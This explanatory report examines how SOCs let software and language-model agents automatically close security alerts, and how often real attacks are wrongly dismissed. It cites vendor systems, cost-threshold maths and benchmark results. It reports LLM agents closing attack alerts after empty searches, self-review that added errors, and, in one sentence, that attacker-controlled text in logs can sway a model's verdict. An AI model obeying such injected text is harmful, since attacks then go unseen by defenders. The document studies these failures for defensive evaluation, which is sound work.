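# Human Review of Automatically Dismissed Security Alerts

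## Security alerts, automatic dismissal and the cost of a wrong closure

A security operations centre (SOC) is the team that watches an organisation's computers, accounts and networks for attacks. Its daily work is largely handling alerts, which are messages from monitoring software that some activity has matched a pattern associated with an attack. Most alerts turn out to be harmless, and many SOCs receive more of them than their staff can read. Organisations have responded by letting software close some alerts before anyone has looked at them, which is called automatic dismissal. A wrong closure occurs when the software closes an alert that belonged to a real attack.

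### From detection rule to decision

An alert begins with a detection rule, a written condition that monitoring software checks against network traffic or system logs. In *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, Yang, Chen and colleagues reconstructed one attack from the records of the National Center for Supercomputing Applications (NCSA), a research computing centre in Illinois. At 03:42 on 10 November 2021, an attacker entered a database server through an account that had no password. No rule covered that step, so no alert fired. Two minutes later the server scanned 250 outside machines within five seconds, which matched a rule in Zeek, the centre's network monitor, and triggered the first alert.

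Alerts then go to the SIEM (security information and event management system), the platform where a SOC collects its logs and alerts. *99% False Positives* (Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic, 2022) describes how the SIEM converts messages from firewalls, servers and antivirus programs into a common format, links related events through correlation rules that the SOC's own staff often write, ranks the results and puts them on a dashboard. Some practitioners use "alert" for the output of a single tool and "alarm" for what the SIEM produces by combining the output of several. Others use "alert" for both, which is one reason published alert counts are hard to compare.

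In the traditional arrangement, alerts then go to human analysts, who work in three tiers. The first tier sorts incoming alerts, the second investigates incidents, and the third does forensics and hunts for attacks that no rule has caught, according to *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026). A first-tier analyst checks, for example, whether the activity is still going on and which programs were running on the server, then either closes the alert as harmless or escalates it to someone more senior for a decision. In the NCSA case, the attack had set off 1,101 alerts by the time an analyst recognised it at 07:11 and cut the server off.

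Staff can ignore an alert even after it has been escalated. Before attackers stole card data from the American retailer Target in 2013, a newly installed detection tool flagged their malware. The company's SOC in Bangalore escalated the alert to Minneapolis, where staff ignored it, according to Alahmadi and colleagues.

Dismissal differs from suppression, although writers often blur the two. A suppression rule drops an alert or merges it into a summary with similar ones before it reaches the queue, so there is never a case to decide. In a dismissal, an analyst or a program judges a case harmless, records that verdict and closes it. Ndichu and colleagues use "suppress" for any filter that removes alerts before an analyst sees them, which includes much automatic dismissal. The distinction matters when someone wants to review an alert later, because a dismissed alert normally leaves a record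 with a verdict, while suppression can destroy detail. At NCSA, Zeek merged many scanning alerts into summaries that omitted the list of machines scanned, and Yang and colleagues could at first identify the target in only 52% of 14.4 million alerts.

With a human in the loop, a program recommends closing a security alert and a person must approve the closure. With a human on the loop, the program closes alerts itself while a person supervises and can override it. Only the second arrangement is automatic dismissal, and the override is useful only if the supervisor has a way to learn which closures to question.

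SOCs use both arrangements. *State of AI in the SOC 2026* (Kohgadai, 2026) reports a survey by Prophet Security, which sells an AI platform for investigating alerts. Among respondents whose SOC already ran AI, 57% required a person to review every verdict before closure, and 40% had senior analysts spot-check a sample. The split is rough because there were only about 100 AI users and they could evidently give more than one answer. Still, about two in five did not require human review of every verdict before closure.

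### False alarms and benign triggers

"False positive" is the usual name for an alert that did not matter, but it covers two kinds of alert. Alahmadi and colleagues interviewed 21 practitioners in seven SOCs and found that they distinguished false alarms from benign triggers. A false alarm results from an error in the rule or tool, with no real security event behind it. A benign trigger occurs when a rule correctly matches the activity it was written to detect, but that activity is legitimate in the organisation. One interviewee gave the example of rules that detect outdated versions of Java, which work perfectly but produce a great many alerts at companies that knowingly run outdated Java. Another rule looked for "drop table", a command that attackers use to destroy databases, and fired every time a customer of the SOC sold furniture described in those words. The SOC could not switch that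 rule off because an attacker might one day use the same words.

Better detection software will reduce false alarms but do much less to reduce benign triggers, because the detection rule has no access to the facts about the organisation that make them benign. Software that closes alerts therefore has to obtain those facts elsewhere or infer them from how analysts treated similar alerts before.

Yang and colleagues add a third category, the attack attempt, in which someone attacks but fails. They sorted the 14.4 million network alerts that NCSA recorded between December 2020 and July 2022 by cause. Benign triggers caused 49% and attack attempts 27%, while the researchers could not explain another 24%. Successful attacks caused 1,114 alerts, about 0.01%.

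The benign triggers were hard work to identify, even with help from two of the centre's analysts. Many came from hired testers probing the network, others from failures in the logging system or from websites that the centre hosted for research partners. The most persistent apparent attacker, active on 573 days, was a scanner that a member of the SOC had set up as a test and never documented. The unexplained quarter may contain more benign triggers, but the researchers do not rule out real attacks that the SOC missed.

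### How heavy the load is

The Oxford study (Alahmadi et al.) and the NCSA study describe SOCs before 2025 and before language models became common in this work. In the Oxford team's preliminary survey of 20 practitioners, only two used any tool based on machine learning. Fourteen agreed that their tools frequently produced false positives, and twelve found the number of alerts overwhelming. Eighteen thought automated systems could not do detection and first analysis without a person. Five thought their tools frequently missed attacks, six disagreed and nine took no side.

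The study's title comes from a lead analyst who said that "99% of the alarms we generate are false positives" and that the team had to look at them anyway. This is one person's estimate, and Alahmadi and colleagues read it as referring mostly to benign triggers. That reading would also explain why analysts in an earlier interview study were fairly untroubled by false positives, if they did not count benign triggers as errors. The Oxford sample was small and came through the researchers' own contacts, and five of the seven SOCs were in the UK, so the study is weak evidence of how many alerts analysts get, though it is good evidence of how they think about them.

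The NCSA logs provide much better counts. The centre recorded about 135,000 network alerts a day until August 2020 and about 25,000 a day in the later period. In the later period, an automatic system handled 45% of the alerts without human involvement by blocking the internet addresses behind them. That left roughly 13,800 a day for a SOC of nine people. Yang and colleagues acknowledge the limits of studying a single site. NCSA runs an unusually open network, and their data exclude alerts from individual computers and commercial tools, so the true total was higher.

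They also checked the alerts against 11 successful attacks from 2018 to 2022 and found that the network alerts had missed four. Account owners noticed two of these, and the other two were found through outside parties or other tools, such as a mailing list for network administrators. All four involved compromised user accounts. An intruder who logs in with a valid password and takes a few documents or sends a handful of phishing emails does little that a network monitor can detect. The error rate of a system that closes alerts doesn't include attacks like these, because they produced no alerts to close.

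More recent figures come mainly from surveys, and mostly from vendors. In Prophet's survey of 250 security professionals, Kohgadai reports a median of about 100 alerts a day and a mean close to 1,000, because a few very large organisations raise the mean. Respondents said they left 28% of alerts uninvestigated on average, and 60% said an alert they had ignored or never investigated later proved to matter. Expert Insights' *Security Teams Ignore Nearly A Third Of Alerts* (2026) notes that these figures are self-reported. In a Ponemon Institute survey, the average organisation received 4,330 alerts a day and investigated only 37% of them. TechSpective's *Your SOC Is Investigating Less Than Half Its Alerts Every Day* (2026) notes that the survey's sponsor, Crogl, sells an AI platform for security operations.

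The two estimates of the share of alerts left uninvestigated, 28% and 63%, are too far apart for either to be treated as generally true. The surveys probably reached organisations of different sizes and may have counted different things as an alert. In both, many teams cannot read every alert, which is plausible given the workload. Spending ten minutes on each of 4,500 daily alerts would occupy nearly 94 full-time analysts, according to the SANS Institute's *AI-Human Collaboration in Modern SOCs* (2026), a paper sponsored by the company TandemTrace. Crowley (2025) found in *SANS SOC Survey 2025* that a fully staffed SOC most commonly has two to ten people.

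Without automatic dismissal, alerts often pile up in a backlog and only sometimes get a careful human review. A cruder way to cope is to switch off detection rules. In Prophet's survey, 40% of respondents had switched one off, or said they might, because they lacked the people to investigate its alerts.

### Ten thousand alerts

Suppose a SOC receives 10,000 alerts, of which 10 belong to attacks. A program closes 90% of the benign alerts and 2 of the 10 attack alerts.

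| | Closed by the program | Sent to analysts | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack alerts | 2 | 8 | 10 |
| Benign alerts | 8,991 | 999 | 9,990 |
| All alerts | 8,993 | 1,007 | 10,000 |

The investigation load is the share of all alerts that reach an analyst, here 1,007 out of 10,000, or about 10%. The negative predictive value is the share of dismissed alerts that were benign, 8,991 out of 8,993, or 99.98%. The false-negative rate is the share of attack alerts that the program dismissed, 2 out of 10, or 20%.

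These figures are all correct and describe the same program. It closes a fifth of the attack alerts, yet a vendor could accurately advertise that it removes nine-tenths of the work and that 99.98% of its closures are right.

The negative predictive value looks so good because attacks are so rare. Write *p* for the share of alerts that belong to attacks, *s* for the share of benign alerts that the program closes and *f* for its false-negative rate. The negative predictive value is then

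*s*(1 − *p*) / [*s*(1 − *p*) + *f p*].

When *p* is 0.001, the term containing *f* has little effect on the result. If the program had closed all ten attack alerts along with the same 8,991 benign ones, 99.89% of its closures would still have been correct. Catching every attack alert instead of none would raise that figure by only about a tenth of a percentage point. At NCSA, attack alerts were more than ten times rarer. Anyone judging a system that closes alerts therefore needs its false-negative rate, which is harder to measure because it requires knowing which of the closed alerts belonged to attacks.

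The false-negative rate can also be misleading because it counts alerts, and one attack may set off a single alert or a thousand. The 1,114 attack alerts in the later NCSA period came from three attacks. The database break-in set off 1,101, an attack that misused an open port set off 12, and an insider mining cryptocurrency set off one, on a day with 24,921 alerts in all. A program that dismissed only the 13 alerts from the last two attacks would have left no alerts from either, yet its false-negative rate would have been just over 1%. If it had instead dismissed half of the alerts from the database break-in, its rate would have been close to 50%, but hundreds of alerts would have remained to reveal the attack.

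### Why an error in closing is different

When a program escalates a harmless alert, an analyst has to spend time investigating it. Prophet's respondents put a thorough investigation at about 75 minutes on average, with a median near 45, so the time adds up when this happens hundreds of times a week. But the analyst's job includes finding such mistakes, so they close the alert and can report the rule or program that sent it.

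When an alert is wrongly closed by automatic dismissal, no analyst sees it. The case is marked benign, and nothing in the normal routine reopens it. This is worse than leaving the alert in the backlog, where it is still recorded as undecided. Ndichu and colleagues define a separate measure, the uninvestigated rate, for alerts that nobody has decided on. Automatic closure removes an alert from that count even though nobody has looked at it.

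The error may still come to light in other ways. The attacker may trigger another alert, though a program that closed the first for a bad reason may well close the next for the same reason. A member of staff may report something odd. In *2026 SANS SOC Survey Insights* (Crowley, 2026), 77% of respondents said that user reports trigger a response from their SOC. An analyst may also go looking without an alert. Each of these depends on luck or spare time, and the evidence can be deleted first. Investigators use detailed connection logs to trace an intruder, and NCSA keeps these logs for only two years.

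Analysts already act on this difference in consequences. People at firms that monitor other companies' networks told Alahmadi and colleagues that they passed on more alarms than necessary, partly from fear of looking incompetent or incurring fines. That caution wastes their customers' time. Such fears don't affect a program that closes alerts, so the people who configure it decide how strongly it favours escalation.

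## How software decides to close an alert

SOCs use three kinds of software to keep harmless alerts away from analysts: fixed suppression rules, classifiers trained on analysts' past verdicts, and language-model agents that search the logs before giving a verdict. With each kind, someone has to decide how much risk of wrongly closing an alert is acceptable.

### Suppression rules

A suppression rule suppresses any alert whose fields, such as its type, source address and account name, match a condition that someone has written. For example, a rule might drop every port-scan alert triggered by the company's own vulnerability scanner. The rule does not calculate a score or estimate risk.

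Such rules need few resources and are easy to read, but they check only the fields they name. An attacker who took over the scanner could scan the whole network without an analyst seeing an alert. If the scanner were retired and another machine got its address, the rule would apply to that machine too. Ndichu and colleagues list blanket suppression rules among the habits analysts develop when they receive too many poor alerts, and warn that skilled attackers can exploit the resulting blind spots.

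### Classifiers trained on past verdicts

A SOC's closed cases record which alerts its analysts judged harmless, and software can learn from them. The simplest method is to copy the last verdict on a similar alert. In 2016, Kavaler, Hudson and Bierma tried this on about 611,000 alerts from Sandia National Laboratories, an American research organisation, in *Exploiting Time and Subject Locality for Fast, Efficient, and Understandable Alert Triage*. Analysts there had "promoted" about 5% of the alerts, or passed them on for further attention.

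In one model, an analyst labels every second alert on a subject and the software copies each label to the next alert. This halves the labelling. Of 31,349 promoted alerts, 97.2% ended up with the right label and the model missed 883. The 97.2% overstates the software's accuracy because it includes the alerts that analysts labelled by hand. If analysts labelled about half of the promoted alerts themselves, the software missed nearly 6% of the rest.

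The best model relied on Sandia's alerts arriving in groups, each covering one subject and one round of data collection. Analysts inspected 1% of each group, with a minimum of one alert. If their labels agreed, the software applied the same label to the rest of the group. If not, analysts labelled the whole group. This cut the labelling by 92.3% and still gave 99.1% of promoted alerts the right label. It worked because only 0.03% of the groups contained a mixture of promoted and closed alerts. But in a group of 100 or fewer, a single alert determined the label for all the others, so one attack alert among many harmless ones would usually have gone unseen.

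A classifier combines many facts about an alert, called features, into a score between 0 and 1, and the program closes the alert if the score is below a threshold. Features may include the alert's severity, the importance of the machine and how often analysts have closed similar alerts. Ndichu and colleagues found that developers often use gradient boosting, which builds a series of small decision trees, each correcting the errors of those before it.

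Kaspersky, a Russian security company, uses a classifier of this kind, called the "Auto-Analyst", in the SOC that monitors its customers' networks (Soldatov, 2024, *Will AI replace SOC analysts?*). The company trained it on SIEM alerts and the SOC's verdicts on them, using fields that its experts chose for each type of alert. The model only has to recognise harmless alerts, which Soldatov considers easier than recognising attacks because legitimate activity changes more slowly. Kaspersky sets a score threshold based on the error rate it is willing to accept, and alerts that score above the threshold go to analysts. The Auto-Analyst handles about 30% of all alerts. Soldatov gives no measured rate of wrong closures.

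He also recommends that when the Auto-Analyst has rejected dozens of similar alerts, the SOC turn those verdicts into a SIEM filtering rule, if an analyst approves it. The approval matters because the rule will drop future alerts of that type without scoring them.

Sophos, a British security company, has published a much fuller account of a similar system. Turcotte, Labrèche and Paquette (2025), in *Automated Alert Classification and Triage (AACT)*, describe a classifier that predicts whether a Sophos analyst would place an alert in an investigation. Most of its features summarise what analysts have recently done. For each category of alert, the system calculates

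investigation rate = alerts investigated / alerts resolved

over the past 1, 7 and 30 days, for the customer concerned and for all customers together. It does the same for every account, machine or address in the alert and keeps the highest value. Other features record how long ago the customer last had an alert of this category and how late in an attack such activity usually comes.

Suppose analysts resolved 200 alerts of one category for a customer in the past 30 days and investigated four of them. The investigation rate is 0.02, which lowers the score of the next such alert. If analysts then start investigating alerts about one of the customer's accounts, that account's one-day rate rises, and the next alert that involves it will tend to score higher. The scores change without retraining the model, but analysts' mistakes spread in the same way, since every wrong closure lowers the rate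 and makes another wrong closure more likely.

Sophos ran AACT on about 3.1 million alerts over six months, and it closed 61% of them. The company estimated a false-negative rate of 1.36% by sending analysts a sample of the alerts that AACT would otherwise have closed. Rules and de-duplication had already removed many easy alerts, so 61% is a larger saving than it would be on raw alerts. A false negative here is an alert that an analyst would have investigated, whether or not it belonged to an attack. In all but two cases, the event behind the missed alert also set off other alerts that AACT classified correctly. Turcotte and colleagues traced both exceptions to alerts that analysts had mislabelled.

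### Agents that gather evidence

A classifier uses only the features its developers prepared, but an agent built on a large language model can look for more information. The agent receives the alert as text, along with instructions and tools for querying logs, user records and lists of known malicious addresses. It can use the result of one query to form the next, and it finishes by writing a verdict with reasons.

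*CORTEX* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2025) divides this work among several agents. An orchestrator runs the process and passes results between stages. A behaviour-analysis agent reads the alert and assigns it to one or more of seven workflows, such as new user accounts or logins from distant places. Each workflow has an evidence agent, which queries the organisation's systems and applies a predefined test. For example, two logins call for action if they were more than 500 miles apart and the user could not have travelled that far in the time between them. A reasoning agent then compares the findings and writes the report.

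If any workflow calls for escalation, CORTEX escalates the alert. Otherwise it marks the alert as non-actionable and gives one of four reasons: expected behaviour, a flawed detection rule, faulty data, or "undetermined", which means not enough evidence. A SOC that automatically closed every non-actionable alert would therefore close some because a log was missing.

Wei and colleagues tested CORTEX on records of real investigations. For alerts that needed action, it reached an F1 score of 0.78, compared with 0.66 for a single agent with the same tools. F1 combines the share of escalations that were correct with the share of actionable alerts that the system caught. It therefore doesn't show how often CORTEX would have closed an alert about a real attack, and the results table doesn't give that rate separately. In a simulation in *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026),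 a language model closed about 90% of false alerts, but it also closed a third to a half of the alerts in which an attack was visible to it.

Gathering evidence takes time. CORTEX needed a median of 152 seconds per alert and the single agent needed 45, while AACT takes about three. *Carbon Filter* (Oliver and Batta, 2024) gives a theoretical maximum of 20 million alerts an hour for a statistical filter that handles alerts from individual computers. Agents are still cheap compared with analysts. In *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (2026), six designs using GPT-4.1 cost between $0.016 and $0.109 per alert.

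### The closing threshold

Since the software itself costs so little to run, the decision to close an alert depends mainly on the price of an analyst's time and the loss from a missed attack. Let *p* be the probability that an alert belongs to an attack, *R* the cost of a human review and *M* the loss if the SOC misses the attack. Closing the alert has an expected cost of *pM*. Sending it to a reviewer who always recognises attacks costs *R*. Closing is therefore cheaper when

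*p* < *R* / *M*.

If a review costs $10 and a missed attack costs $50,000, the threshold is 10 / 50,000 = 0.0002. The software should then close an alert only if fewer than one in 5,000 similar alerts belong to an attack.

Reviewers miss attacks too. If they miss a share *m*, the expected cost of a review is *R* + *pmM*, and closing is cheaper when *pM* < *R* + *pmM*. Rearranged, this gives

*p* < *R* / ((1 − *m*)*M*).

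The threshold rises to about 0.00022 if reviewers miss a tenth of attacks and to 0.0004 if they miss half, because an unreliable review is worth less. *Toward Responsible AI-Augmented Cyber Defense* (2026) illustrates this effect with a model in which analysts judge alerts with 90% accuracy. When analysts could review all alerts instead of 12%, the false-alarm rate fell from 12.6% to 0.7%, but detection also fell, from 97.1% to 88.5%, because analysts had more chances to dismiss real attacks.

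*Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (Chowdhury and Tanvir, 2026) uses the formula *R* / (*R* + *M*) because it counts a review as a cost only if the alert turns out to be harmless. When *M* is thousands of times larger than *R*, the result is almost the same as *R* / *M*.

The value of *M* matters far more. Ndichu and colleagues cite an IBM report's estimate that the average data breach cost $4.88 million in 2024. Using that figure for *M* would lower the threshold to about two in a million. Most missed attacks probably cost much less, and closing one alert may do no harm if the same attack sets off others. *M* should therefore be the extra loss from closing this particular alert. That loss is high for a lone alert from a critical server and low for the five-hundredth alert from one noisy scan.

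Even 0.0002 is a strict threshold for a SOC whose tools have already filtered out most harmless events. In 2023, 7.5% of the alerts at Kaspersky's SOC were linked to real incidents, which is about 370 times the highest risk at which closing an alert would be justified under the assumed costs.

A six-month dataset that Sophos used to develop AACT also allows a rough calculation for that system. Analysts investigated about 162,000 alerts in the dataset, and AACT closed about 729,000. At a false-negative rate of 1.36%, about 2,200 of those closures, or 0.3%, would have been alerts worth investigating. That share is 15 times the assumed threshold. If a review costs $10, closing these alerts saves money only if missing one that deserved investigation costs less than about $3,300 on average. The average cost may well be that low, because some investigations find no attack and most of the missed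 events set off other alerts.

Kaspersky and Sophos set the threshold by an acceptable error rate, so they don't need to estimate *M*. A SOC can do this by ranking past alerts by score and raising the cut-off until the share of attack alerts below it reaches the limit. Ndichu and colleagues give 2% as a typical limit on this share, the false-negative rate. In past data that excluded alerts AACT had already closed, Sophos could have closed another 34% of alerts with a false-negative rate of 1.5%. This method works as long as attack alerts generally score higher than harmless ones, even if the scores are not accurate probabilities. But it treats a missed alert from a test laptop the same as one from the payroll server.

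In *REFINE*, Chen, Long and Wang (2026) worked with alerts from a large company's security operations center. They had a language model write and revise a "skill", a document that tells an agent how to judge alerts. They accepted a version only if the agent using it missed none of the threats among 100 past alerts, and from the accepted versions they chose the one that closed the most harmless alerts. If no version passed, all the alerts would go to analysts.

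Passing this test is weaker evidence than it seems, because in two of the four scenarios the 100 alerts included only eight or nine threats. An agent that misses a quarter of all threats still has a 10% chance of catching all eight. On later alerts, the chosen agents caught every threat in three scenarios but only 81% in the fourth.

### Why a confidence score is not a probability

The cost formula works only if *p* is a real probability. A model is calibrated if, for example, about 1% of the alerts it gives a 1% chance of being attacks really are attacks. Many classifiers are not calibrated, partly because attacks are so rare that developers often add extra attack examples to the training data or leave out harmless ones. If half of the training alerts are attacks but only one in 1,000 is in real use, a score of 0.5 from an otherwise accurate model corresponds to a true probability of about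 0.001.

Developers can correct the scores after training. They take labelled alerts that were not used in training, compare the model's scores with how often attacks occurred, and fit a curve that converts each score into an estimated probability of attack. Platt scaling uses an S-shaped curve, while isotonic regression uses a series of steps that never go down. Chowdhury and Tanvir applied these methods to two classifiers on UNSW-NB15, a public benchmark of network traffic. They report that calibrated scores with a cost-based threshold reduced losses by orders of magnitude in a simulation. But they used a threshold of 0.09 for the calibrated scores and 0.5 or 0.7 for the raw ones. Lowering the threshold that far would catch many more attacks by itself, so the simulation does not show how much calibration helped.

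They also added a safety rule that escalates any alert with a calibrated score between 0.45 and 0.55, because they considered the model's prediction uncertain in that range. The rule never changes a decision, since those alerts are already far above the escalation threshold of 0.09. When missing an attack is much worse than reviewing an alert, the decision to escalate is most in doubt for alerts close to the threshold.

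Calibration is also hard to verify when the threshold is as low as 0.0002. Analysts would have to review about 15,000 low-scoring alerts and find no attacks before they could be 95% confident that the true attack rate was below 0.0002. At $10 a review, that would cost $150,000.

The confidence that a language model states in its verdict is even harder to use. When an agent writes that it is 99% sure an alert is harmless, the number is generated text, and nothing guarantees that 99 out of 100 such alerts are harmless. Even if they were, a 1% error rate would be 50 times the threshold. A SOC could treat the stated confidence as a raw score and calibrate it against analysts' verdicts. But if the agent gives 99% for most alerts, calibration cannot separate the safe ones from the dangerous ones.

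### How widely SOCs use these systems

Surveys from 2026 show that AI is common in security work but give much less information about how often it closes alerts on its own. Help Net Security's *The best defense against AI attacks turns out to be a skeptical human* reports on a SANS survey of 536 IT and security professionals, 78% of whom said they actively used AI in their security strategy, up from about half of respondents a year earlier. However, 63% reported significant shortcomings when AI detects or responds to threats, and two-thirds said AI guidance had misdirected them at least once in the past year. Matt Bromiley, a SANS instructor, said practitioners were comfortable letting AI classify threats but far less comfortable letting it confirm that an attack was real.

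In another survey, from Dropzone AI, which sells AI agents for SOCs, 39% of respondents had AI in full production for tasks such as incident response and threat hunting, and 39% used it for autonomous investigations (Kelly, 2026, *Security leaders are embracing AI in the SOC*). The second figure does not mean that 39% let AI close alerts by itself, because a person may still approve the closure after an autonomous investigation. Prophet's survey is more relevant here, though its group of AI users was small. About two in five of them did not require human review of every verdict.

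The figures of 30% from Kaspersky and 61% from Sophos come from vendors' reports about their own products, and describe software that closes alerts in working SOCs. But in both cases the company that built the software also runs the SOC, and a customer that bought a similar product might restrict it more.

Advertised accuracy is less informative. *InsightIDR AI Alert Triage Automatically Classifies Alerts with 99.93% Benign Alert Accuracy* (2025) promotes a product of the American security company Rapid7. If the 99.93% is a negative predictive value, the share of alerts classified as benign that are in fact benign, readers can learn little from it about missed attacks.

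## How often automatic dismissal closes real attacks

SOCs seldom know which of their closed alerts belonged to attacks. Two studies from late 2026 avoided this problem by using attacks in which every step was recorded. One replayed logs from a prepared attack scenario, and the other simulated a company. In both, general-purpose language models that decided alone closed more than a third of the attack alerts.

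### Five agents on the same alerts

Saimon Tsegai and colleagues built the ALERT-BENCH benchmark for *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (October 2026). They took four days of logs from a public dataset that labels every event in the attack and replayed them through Wazuh, an open-source SIEM. They sampled 1,247 of the resulting alerts, 225 of which belonged to the attack. An agent received one alert at a time and had to search the SIEM for any further evidence. It then escalated or dismissed the alert without access to the correct answer.

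They compared five agent designs, all running on OpenAI's GPT-4.1 with the same search tools.

| Design | How it reaches a verdict | Attack alerts missed | Investigation load |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct-Prompt | Makes up to three searches, then decides | 40.4% | 10.8% |
| Self-Refine | Investigates, then criticises and revises its own verdict | 51.1% | 14.0% |
| ReAct | Uses each search result to choose the next search | 51.6% | 9.9% |
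| Self-Consistency | Runs three ReAct investigations and takes the majority verdict | 54.2% | 8.5% |
| Chain-of-Verification | Writes and answers checking questions, then revises its verdict | 70.2% | 10.9% |

Tsegai and colleagues do not list every one of these figures, but the missing ones follow from their other counts.

Direct-Prompt, the simplest design, performed best and processed the least text, about 5,000 tokens (word fragments) per alert, compared with 33,000 for Chain-of-Verification. Direct-Prompt wrongly closed 91 attack alerts but escalated only one harmless alert. An agent that accounted for how much more harmful a missed attack is than an unnecessary review would have escalated many more harmless alerts and closed far fewer attack alerts.

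The five designs often missed different alerts. Only 26 of the 225 attack alerts were missed by all five, and only 32 were caught by all five. If a SOC ran all five and sent analysts every alert that at least one design escalated, it would miss only those 26 attack alerts (11.6%). But it would run five investigations per alert, and analysts would receive 27% of all alerts.

Few of the misses were unavoidable. The researchers found three attack alerts among the 225 whose log line also appeared in harmless activity, identical except for the time and a process number.

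### What came before a wrong closure

Tsegai and colleagues then examined the transcripts of all 6,235 investigations. Wrong closures were especially common when an agent's searches had returned nothing. ReAct dismissed 69 of the 70 attack alerts for which it found no records (98.6%), and 47 of the 155 for which at least one search returned something (30.3%). Direct-Prompt dismissed 44 of 55 when it found nothing and 47 of 170 when it found something. Both designs made 47 errors after finding records, so all 25 of ReAct's additional misses came from investigations that had found none.

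An empty result means only that one search found nothing, perhaps because the agent chose the wrong time window or searched for something too specific. In another of the study's tests, an agent searched for the exact web address in its alert. The attacker had requested that address only once while trying many others, so the search returned only the original alert, and the agent closed the alert.

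The agents nevertheless treated empty search results as evidence of safety. Across the five designs, they closed 1,148 alerts after finding no records, and 211 of those, or 18%, were part of the attack. Attack alerts also made up 18% of the whole sample, so finding no records did not make an alert less likely to be part of the attack. Closing alerts on this basis does little visible harm when most alerts are benign, because most of the closures are correct.

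Empty searches cannot explain all 602 wrong closures across the five designs, because in 391 of them the agent had found at least one record. Alerts that are hard to search for may also be hard to judge for other reasons, so a better search tool would not necessarily lower the 98.6% to 30.3%.

When asked to check its own work, the agent introduced more errors than it corrected. With Self-Refine, it changed 95 verdicts, correcting 16 errors and introducing 79. With Chain-of-Verification, it corrected 25 and introduced 132. In 74 of the 95 Self-Refine changes, the agent had found no new record and had only reinterpreted what it already had.

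Self-Refine mostly turned correct dismissals into escalations, which raised the number of harmless alerts sent to analysts from 8 to 65 but barely changed the number of attack alerts it caught. Chain-of-Verification did more serious harm because its review reduced the number of attack alerts caught from 121 to 67, raising the share missed from 46% to 70%.

The agents also put no extra work into dismissals. Since nobody may look at a dismissed alert again, a dismissal should rest on at least as much evidence as an escalation. The average number of searches before the two decisions differed by no more than 25% in every design, but in four of the five the agents found fewer records before a dismissal. ReAct averaged 0.92 successful searches before a dismissal and 1.24 before an escalation. Harmless events may leave fewer related records to find, which could explain part of this gap. But none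 of the five designs required an agent to search more thoroughly before dismissing an alert.

### What kind of attack the agents missed

The 40.4% comes from one scenario, which Tsegai and colleagues chose from eight because it had the fewest alerts, making it practical to run repeatedly. Two rules that detect web-server errors produced 220 of the 225 attack alerts, and neither fired on harmless activity in the sample. Someone who knew this could have caught 98% of the attack alerts, with no false alarms, by escalating every alert from those two rules.

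Almost all of these alerts came from an attacker probing a website. In 126 cases the attacker was guessing the names of hidden directories, and in 94 they were scanning the site's WordPress software for weaknesses. Public websites attract such probes constantly, and an analyst might close many of these alerts too. Only two came from the later stage, when the attacker tried to gain greater control of a machine. The study therefore gives a fair estimate of how often these agents dismissed signs of probing, but almost no information about how often they would dismiss signs of a successful break-in.

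The choice of model also matters. GPT-4.1 dates from April 2025, and each design investigated each alert only once. The researchers also built a sixth design, whose F1 score ranged from 0.10 to 0.95 across five other models. This design requires stronger evidence to close an alert than to escalate it, and with GPT-4.1 it missed only 3.1% of the attack alerts. The high miss rates are therefore not an inherent limit of language models, or even of GPT-4.1.

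All 225 attack alerts came from a single campaign. Chain-of-Verification escalated the fewest, 67, so analysts using any of the five designs would still have had dozens of chances to notice the attacker. Because the benchmark contains only one attack, it cannot measure how often a system would dismiss every alert from an attack.

### Closed alerts and lost attacks

Jérémy Canale measured how often automatic dismissal closes real attacks in *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, a preprint from November 2026. He simulated a company with 200 employees and about 415,000 log events a day, based on Google's published descriptions of its own systems. He planted the attacks himself, so he could follow each one from the first log entry to the analysts' queue.

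In his simulation, a detection stage runs before the language model. It adds up weak signals about the same person, device or service, giving less weight to frequent signals, and raises an alert when the combined risk is high enough. In a day and a half of simulated activity, this stage produced 114 alerts and detected 39 of 73 attacks. The other 34 attacks produced no alert, so they never reached the model.

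For each alert, the model received up to 25 of the underlying events and some background, such as an employee's role and usual working hours. If it classified the alert as benign with a stated confidence of at least 0.7, the system closed the alert. Canale tested two Google models, each with and without tools to search for more evidence.

| Triage | False alerts per day | Attack alerts closed | Detected attacks left with no alert |
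|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.7 | – | – |
| Gemini 3.1 flash-lite | 2.7 | 31 of 59 | 17 of 39 |
| Gemini 4 | 3.3 | 21 of 59 | 12 of 39 |
| Gemini 4 with search tools | 9.3 | 18 of 46 | 9 of 39 |

Without search tools, the models removed about 90% of the false alerts. With flash-lite, the share of alerts in the analysts' queue that belonged to attacks rose from 57% to 88%. But the models also removed every alert for 12 to 17 of the attacks that the company had already detected. Search tools raised the share of all attacks that flash-lite kept in the queue from 30% to 47%, but they also raised the number of false alerts it let through from 2.7 to 18.7 a day.

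Canale counts an attack as lost only when all its alerts have been closed, and reports lost attacks separately from the number of attack alerts closed. As in the NCSA cases, one wrong closure can hide an attack that set off a single alert, while an attack with many alerts can stay visible after several of them are closed.

For the same reason, reducing the number of wrongly closed alerts may reduce the number of lost attacks by a smaller proportion. When Canale let flash-lite close an alert only if the model's stated confidence was at least 0.9 and the detection stage had not rated the risk very high, the model closed 17 attack alerts instead of 31, a drop of almost half. The number of lost attacks fell by only about a third, from 17 to 11.

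In a fuller pipeline where fixed rules limited what the model could close, Gemini 4 closed 109 alerts containing attack events over three simulated periods without losing an attack, but it lost four attacks in three later periods. The detection stage spread the evidence of each attack over several related people and machines, so another alert for the same attack usually remained. The 109 closures could still do some harm, because an analyst who opens the remaining alert may start later or with less evidence.

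Every event the model cited was in the material it had received, so invented evidence did not cause the errors. A repeated run gave the same verdict on all 169 alerts, including those from a warm-up period that did not count towards the results, so running the model twice and comparing the answers would not have caught any errors. Some errors may have come from the limit of 25 events, since for 6 of the 65 alerts that belonged to attacks, the model received no events from the attack. Canale also found that text controlled by an attacker can influence a model's verdict.

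His instructions to the model may have encouraged it to close alerts. He warned it that legitimate activity often looks suspicious, but did not mention that a missed attack does far more harm than an unnecessary review. Different instructions might have produced fewer wrong closures and more work for analysts.

The results need independent confirmation. Canale is the only author, and he tested an overall design from his own earlier essay, though he had little reason to exaggerate a weakness in it. With 39 detected attacks, the gap between 12 and 17 losses could be due to chance. Two further simulated periods gave similar results for flash-lite, with 36% and 33% of all attacks still in the queue, compared with 30% in the first.

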